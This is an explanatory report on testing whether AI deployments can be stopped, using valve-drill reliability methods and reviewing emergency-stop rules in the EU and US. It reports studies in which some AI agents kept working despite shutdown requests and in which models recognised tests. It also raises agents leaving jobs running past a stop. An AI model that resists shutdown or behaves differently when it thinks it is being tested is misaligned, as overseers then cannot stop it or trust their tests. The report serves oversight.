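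The zeros in the table need to be read as cautiously as a run of clean drills. Each model faced 3,000 trials on the developer sessions, and 3,000 independent successes would rule out a failure rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence. But the trials came from only 50 sessions, with 60 trials in each. If the 60 trials in a session gave no more information than a single trial, the limit would be 5.8%. The right figure is between the two. Biyani and colleagues allow for this grouping in their error margins by resampling whole tasks instead of single responses.

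The researchers acknowledge that their experiment has limits. All the tasks are software work. The agents could not influence whether anybody would ask them to stop, and they had only the goals that the task gave them. The researchers also blocked any further commands, so nothing was running that a stop could have ended.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A valve can pass a test and fail in an emergency because the pressure or flow is different. An AI model could respond differently in a test because something in the text it receives marks the situation as one. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

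*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of safety and capability tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each family of commercial models that the paper compared.

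These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such counts to compare safety tests with ordinary traffic, and warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

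A third method examines the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that in all six models it studied, these signals differ enough between test prompts and ordinary ones for a simple classifier to separate many of the prompts. These methods measure different things. After eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

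Models can also recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier studies, one of which found that compliance differed by more than 1% between tests and real use in only five of 25 models. Another found that what models say about being in a test has little effect on what they do. As summarised there, neither result is about stop requests. There is good evidence that many models could tell a typical laboratory test from real use, but much weaker evidence that this changes whether they stop.

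Test designers can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with simulated ordinary use. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in the traditional tests were substantially higher.

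Biyani and colleagues checked their own tests in a similar way, by asking two other models how likely each transcript was to be a test. After the stop request, the average score was 0.95 for the SWE-bench transcripts, 0.98 for the Terminal-Bench ones and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Ordinary transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the developer sessions looked no more like tests than real use did. But the request itself was a strong clue, as the developer sessions had scored only 0.43 before it appeared.

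A stop drill on live traffic is harder for AI agents to recognise because the customers and their tasks are real. The company can make it harder still by sending the stop order through the same channel and in the same words as a real one. The agents may still recognise the drill if customers who have agreed to take part mention it in their instructions.

### A stop that does not ask the model

Shutting down the servers stops the model whether or not it has recognised a drill and however it would have answered. Qwen's 11.7% is therefore not the chance that a stop order to a company running Qwen would fail. If the servers restart by themselves or the engineers miss a copy, the engineers have the same problem with a model that always complies.

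A good score does not guarantee that the stop works either. *ShutdownMod* counts the model's answer as a stop, but the researchers write that this answer "does not establish a lasting process shutdown". The agent's program might ignore the answer, or another copy might take over the task. A regulator should not accept a low rate of non-compliance in place of evidence that the servers shut down and stay off.

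The results matter more when a company relies on its agents' cooperation. Suppose it tells 1,000 agents to stop, and each independently has a 0.3% chance of carrying on. On average, about three would continue, and the chance that all 1,000 stop is only 5%. If the company then shuts down the servers at a fixed deadline, without waiting for replies, any agents still running will stop too.

Many companies would want to give agents that short period before the deadline to finish a payment or record what they have done. An agent that uses the time to continue its task leaves more for staff to reverse, as do any jobs it scheduled before the order arrived. If agents behaved more cautiously in drills than in ordinary work, the company would underestimate how much clearing up a real stop requires.

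The ability to recognise a drill could also matter if engineers use an AI agent to carry out the stop, because the agent would have to work equally well in a drill and in an emergency. The company can avoid this problem by using ordinary software instead.

Staff can recognise a drill too, usually more easily than a model can. If the date is in everyone's calendar, the right people will be at their desks with working passwords. The company can hold some drills without telling the people on call, as long as a few managers know and can cancel them if a customer is at risk.

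## How much credit a regulator could give a partial drill

A regulator can credit a drill only under a rule that requires a company to prove something, and few laws yet require anyone to be able to stop a running AI system. The best known is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring or education, and requires that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The supplier must build in the stop, and the company using the system assigns the people who may press it. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state, give any public authority the power to use the button, or require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

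The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

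Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding stop requirement. Three of those apply to systems in operation: the AI Act, a South Korean law that lets the head of a government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and a Vietnamese law that lets the authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. None of the forty provides for a halt at several stop sites at once. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long this would take to reach every endpoint, but it does not require them to build the capability.

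### The American bill

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to keep the ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no direct access to its servers.

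The company would then confirm that it had complied, and the department would check by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill as introduced does not mention drills, so the first thorough check of a company's stop could come after a real order. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and these could recommend drills. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January and was drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

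If a drill failed, the company might not have to tell anyone. The bill requires a report within 15 days of learning of a "covered incident", which includes interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its actions from a shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real conditions in a controlled environment and uses adversarial methods. It does not define structured testing, but the term must be wider than red-teaming, so it presumably covers tests that lack one of these features. A planned stop drill with a fixed scope and pass criteria seems to qualify. Someone could object that the exclusion is meant for laboratory tests and that a drill on live traffic affects real customers.

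If a drill does count as structured testing, the bill would probably apply as follows:

| What happens in the drill | Reportable incident? | Violation of the duty to be able to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| An expired key leaves servers running | No, since nothing interfered with the instruction | Not if the company fixes it within 30 days |
| An agent blocks the shutdown command | Probably not | Possibly, unless the company has another way to stop the agent |
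| An agent breaks out of the systems in the drill and pursues its own goal elsewhere | Probably, since this happens outside the test | Possibly |

The last row assumes that agents' conduct stops being part of a test once they leave the test environment. The bill's sponsors need the same reading. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, describes that incident as part of an internal evaluation. The bill can cover the incident only under this reading. Even then it may not, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and one of the models involved was unreleased, a doubt Broadband Breakfast also raises.

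The 30-day allowance gives companies a good reason to run drills, because they can find and repair a fault without penalty. But the allowance applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If a company's stop failed in a real emergency because of an expired key, the company could argue that it had broken no rule if it replaced the key within 30 days. This gives companies less reason to look for the fault beforehand.

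A regulator who wants to credit drills also needs to hear about the failed ones. If companies are allowed to withhold these, the regulator will mostly see successes, whatever the true failure rate. It would be better to require a report on every drill and keep the 30-day allowance only for faults that a drill reveals.

### The argument for credit

None of these rules gives a way to decide how much a drill should count. The reasoning behind the valve formula can be adapted into an argument that a company might put to its regulator:

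1. The drill would reveal certain named failures if they were present.
2. The company knows what share of all hidden dangerous failures these make up.
3. A full test at a known interval reveals the rest.
4. Nothing that matters to the stop has changed since the drill.
5. The system and the staff behave in the drill as they would under a real order.

If all five premises are true, the regulator can use the share as the coverage and lower its estimate by the amount the formula gives. The calculation for the example valve relies on the same premises.

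A company can show that a drill reveals named failures by planting examples of them beforehand. Somebody outside the drill team could start an unlisted copy of the model, replace a working key with an expired one, or have an agent schedule a harmless job for midnight. If the team finishes without noticing the copy, the drill is not a reliable way to find forgotten copies. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent may have delegated work to another agent or launched a program that runs independently, so the company could plant such work too. The paper proposes a shutdown controller that finds this work from records the agents cannot alter. Planting a task that is missing from those records would test the records as well as the controller. This method can only test for failures that somebody has thought of.

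Companies are furthest from meeting the premise about the share of all failures that a partial drill detects, because nobody appears to have collected failure rates for AI stops. They could in principle pool their records of partial and full drills, as Brissaud and colleagues did for transmitters. If the true share is around a half, they would need about 96 recorded faults to estimate it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. If each company's stop fails as often as the example valve, 0.02 times a year, recording that many faults would take 4,800 company-years. At one failure every two years, it would take 192 company-years, or about ten years for 20 companies. Either way, the companies would also have to run full tests.

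No law described above sets an interval for full tests. Without full tests, the failures that the drill misses keep accumulating, as they do in a valve. A regulator could set an interval by rule, though it could not supply the missing failure rates that way.

The premise that nothing has changed would be false within days. A company that makes 50 relevant changes a year makes about 12 between quarterly drills. The premise is more plausible for one function at a time. For example, a new model does not affect whether the load balancers can refuse requests, and a new cloud partner does not affect whether the company's own servers stay off. The company and the regulator could agree in advance which changes invalidate which results, to avoid later arguments about whether a change was material.

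Whether a drill resembles a real order also depends on the function. A server that shuts down on command will probably do the same in an emergency, but an AI agent's response can depend on how the instruction is worded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on models from 2025. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions despite the shutdown. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. A drill that used the stronger wording would have greatly understated Grok 4's resistance under the weaker wording. Biyani and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in newer models. A company can avoid most of this problem by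 shutting down the servers without waiting for the agents to agree.

A partial drill can reveal named failures, and for some functions it can resemble a real stop and remain valid for a while. A regulator could supply the full tests. But without knowing what share of failures a partial drill can reveal, the regulator can't calculate how much credit to give it. The regulator can conclude only that certain functions worked in one part of the deployment on a certain date.

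### Four rules applied to one drill

Imagine a company whose largest region carries 40% of its traffic. In a drill, its engineers refuse all ordinary requests to that region and shut down the servers that answer them. All of those servers stop and stay off for an hour. The engineers do not contact the partner cloud that also offers the model or touch the servers where agents are working.

The company wants credit for this. Suppose that it repeats the drill every three months and stops everything once every four years, and that without any partial drills the regulator would expect an order to stop everything to fail one time in 25. Four possible rules would give these results:

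| Rule | Estimated chance that a stop of everything fails |
|---|---|
| No credit | 0.04, or 1 in 25 |
| Credit by deployment share (0.4) | 0.025, or 1 in 40 |
| Coverage factor, if coverage is 0.1 | 0.036, or 1 in 28 |
| Coverage factor, if coverage is 0.7 | 0.014, or 1 in 73 |
| Credit for named functions only | Still 0.04, with a list of functions that worked |

Giving no credit is the easiest rule to defend, because the regulator does not have to judge how good the drill was and the company cannot use an optimistic figure to put off a full test. American nuclear regulators treat part-strokes in much the same way: the full stroke remains due at the next outage whatever the part-stroke showed. However, the company may well have found and repaired real faults through the drill, which makes the stop more reliable whether or not the regulator counts the drill. A company that gets no credit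 for partial drills may also stop holding them. The regulator can prevent this by making the drills compulsory, but companies would then tend to choose the cheapest drill that qualifies.

Credit by deployment share would appeal to a regulator with few technical staff, because traffic graphs are easy to check. It also makes some sense if an order is meant to reduce the number of people using a faulty product, since a company that can reliably cut off 40% of them has achieved part of that aim. But the regulator would be treating deployment share as test coverage, so a company could earn more credit by repeating the same drill in more regions, without testing any new kind of failure. Adding a partner cloud that carries 2% of the traffic would earn almost no credit, although it might reveal much more. Companies would therefore drill on their largest and simplest services and skip the awkward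 ones.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a related criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears that companies would meet the government's standard and go no further, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He objects to a mandatory kill switch in general, not to any way of scoring drills, but his worry applies most strongly to deployment share, because a company can score high on it without being able to stop its agents at all.

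A numerical coverage factor would usefully give a drill more credit for revealing more. The company could compare the value of including the partner cloud with that of drilling more often, as a plant operator does with a valve. But nobody knows the coverage of this drill. It might be 0.7 if most failed stops are caused by servers restarting by themselves, or 0.1 if most are caused by forgotten copies, partners and agents. The drill record would be the same in both cases, but the estimated chance of failure would differ by a factor of more than 2.5.

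Most of these failures are also systematic, so the valve formula would not fit properly even if coverage were measured well. And because arguing for a higher number is cheaper than improving a drill, companies would have a reason to leave unknown failures off their lists. The regulator could reverse this incentive by setting coverage at zero, which amounts to giving no credit, until a company provides evidence for a higher figure. Companies would then gain by collecting and sharing the missing data.

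The remaining rule gives credit only for the functions that the drill tested, with an expiry date and a list of what it left out. For this company, the record might look like this:

| Function | Result | Credit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests in the largest region | Worked | After three months, or when the load balancers change |
| Shut down that region's ordinary servers and keep them off | Worked | After three months, or when the restart settings change |
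| Do the same in other regions | Not tested | No credit |
| Find copies missing from the inventory | Not tested | No credit |
| Have the partner cloud stop its copies | Not tested | No credit |
| Stop running agents and cancel their scheduled jobs | Not tested | No credit |
| Stop everything at once | Not tested in this drill | No credit |

This approach gives credit only for what the drill showed, and a regulator can use it without knowing any failure rates. The credit would excuse the company from repeating the two successful tests until those results expire, but it would not delay the next full stop. The company can earn more credit only by testing something new, so it has a reason to include the partner cloud in the next drill.

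The expiry date is hard to justify because it depends on how often the function breaks. Suppose the regulator wants no more than a 5% chance that a function has broken since the drill. If the function breaks once every 50 years on average, the credit could last about two and a half years, but if it breaks once every two years, the credit could last only about five weeks. The three months in the table are therefore a guess, and the regulator should shorten or lengthen them as results come in.

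Another objection is that the list gives no overall probability, so the regulator still has to judge whether two successes and five gaps are good enough. Companies may split one function into ten to make a short list look long. To keep their credit, they may call a major change minor or even put off a useful security update. They have less room for this if the regulator decides which functions go on the list and which changes cancel the credit for each. The list of untested functions would also help an attacker, so the regulator should keep it confidential. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit is already exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws.

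For now, giving credit for named functions suits AI drills best, because it does not depend on the one premise that nobody can establish. The regulator should also require full tests, since successes on separate functions cannot show that the company can stop everything at once.

### How to get a full test

A process plant shuts down for maintenance every few years, which gives its operator a chance to close the valves fully. An AI service has no such pause, but there are three occasions when a complete stop would cost less than usual:

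| Occasion | What a complete stop could test | What it would leave out | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | All the company's own servers, credentials and restart settings for the new model | Partners, customers and agents that arrive later | Almost none |
| When a model retires | Every region, partner and remaining customer of that model | Anything that depends on the company's other models being off | Small |
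| During a planned outage | The whole deployment at once, including the stop tools | A stop without warning | Large |

Before launch, the company can run artificial traffic and give agents practice tasks, then stop everything. If the stop fails, the company can postpone the launch while it makes repairs. A regulator also has the most influence at this point, because the company wants to start selling. But the result goes out of date quickly, since the deployment may gain customers, tools and partners within weeks.

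Companies regularly retire old models and have to find and switch off every copy anyway. They usually move customers to a newer model first, so little may be left to stop by the last day. A drill at retirement would be more useful if the company gave the stop order while perhaps a tenth of the usual traffic remained, some of it from agents with tools. The company could then restore the model for its last few weeks. The June 2026 withdrawal resembled such a drill in one respect, because Anthropic's other models kept running throughout.

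Only a planned outage of the whole deployment would show whether the stop tool fails when everything else is off. The company could run the drill on a quiet night and combine it with other work, such as replacing network equipment. A one-hour stop each year would use about a ninth of the downtime that a promise of 99.9% availability allows. A company that promises 99.99% has only 53 minutes a year, so it would have to change its contracts or its promise to run an hour-long drill.

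### What a full stop costs other people

Most of the disruption from a drill falls on services that depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take the same risk into account, according to Perez. For a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages, a drill also tests the hospital's own backup. If the backup does not work, it is better to discover this on an agreed night than during an emergency order.

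The choice of backup affects what the drill can test. If the hospital switches to another company's model, the drill can still stop everything. If it switches to an earlier version on the same company's servers, those servers have to stay on and the drill is only partial. The drill is also partial if the company exempts important customers, whose servers may be the ones a regulator would most want to be able to stop.

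Poor records can make a drill more disruptive. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that incomplete records of agents' tasks make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. In a full drill the company interrupts every task on purpose, but it needs the same records afterwards to resume each one without repeating a payment. Customers should know roughly when a drill will take place so that they can pause their riskiest agents, though this makes the drill less like a real order. A reasonable compromise would be to announce a two-week period and keep the exact hour secret.

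Whether frequent full tests are worthwhile depends on figures that nobody has. Suppose a real stop order arrives once in ten years and each full test costs everyone affected a total of $20 million. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and no partial drills, testing every year instead of every four years would reduce PFDavg from 0.04 to 0.01. This would prevent 0.003 failed stops a year and require 0.75 more tests a year. The extra tests would pay for themselves only if a failed stop did more than $5 billion of damage. With ten times as many hidden failures, that threshold would be about $700 million.

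The company is likely to want fewer tests than this calculation supports, because much of the damage from a failed stop would fall on other people. But it also tends to ignore part of the burden tests place on its customers, which would push it toward more. A regulator should count both the damage to others and the burden on customers before setting the interval between tests. The first few full tests are more valuable than the calculation suggests, since they would also show how often stops are broken.

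### Who should choose what to stop

Between full tests, someone has to choose which servers, customers or models each partial drill will stop. The company knows where a drill could do harm, but it also has a reason to pick the parts most likely to pass, so if it chooses, the result is only weak evidence about the rest of the deployment.

The regulator could draw the sample at random from the company's inventory on the morning of the drill. It would first have to check that the inventory is complete, because the company could leave out a server that is hard to shut down.

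The company still needs a way to refuse, because the sample might include a server that a hospital depends on that day. But if it can refuse freely, it effectively chooses the sample. Suppose ten of its 200 server groups are faulty. A random draw of 20 would include at least one of the ten about 66% of the time. If the company could first remove ten groups it considered fragile, and these were the faulty ones, the draw would never include one. A refusal should therefore only postpone the test. The company would record its reason, as nuclear operators do when they delay a valve test, and the group would automatically go into the next drill.

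An independent evaluator might do this job better than a distant government office. Perez reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. The White House accord that several AI companies signed later that month also recommends an independent external auditor or evaluator, though it contains nothing about halting a system. An evaluator working inside the company could check the inventory, draw the sample and watch the drill. The regulator should appoint the evaluator, or at least approve the appointment, and receive the results directly, because an evaluator whom the company can replace may come to prefer drills that pass.
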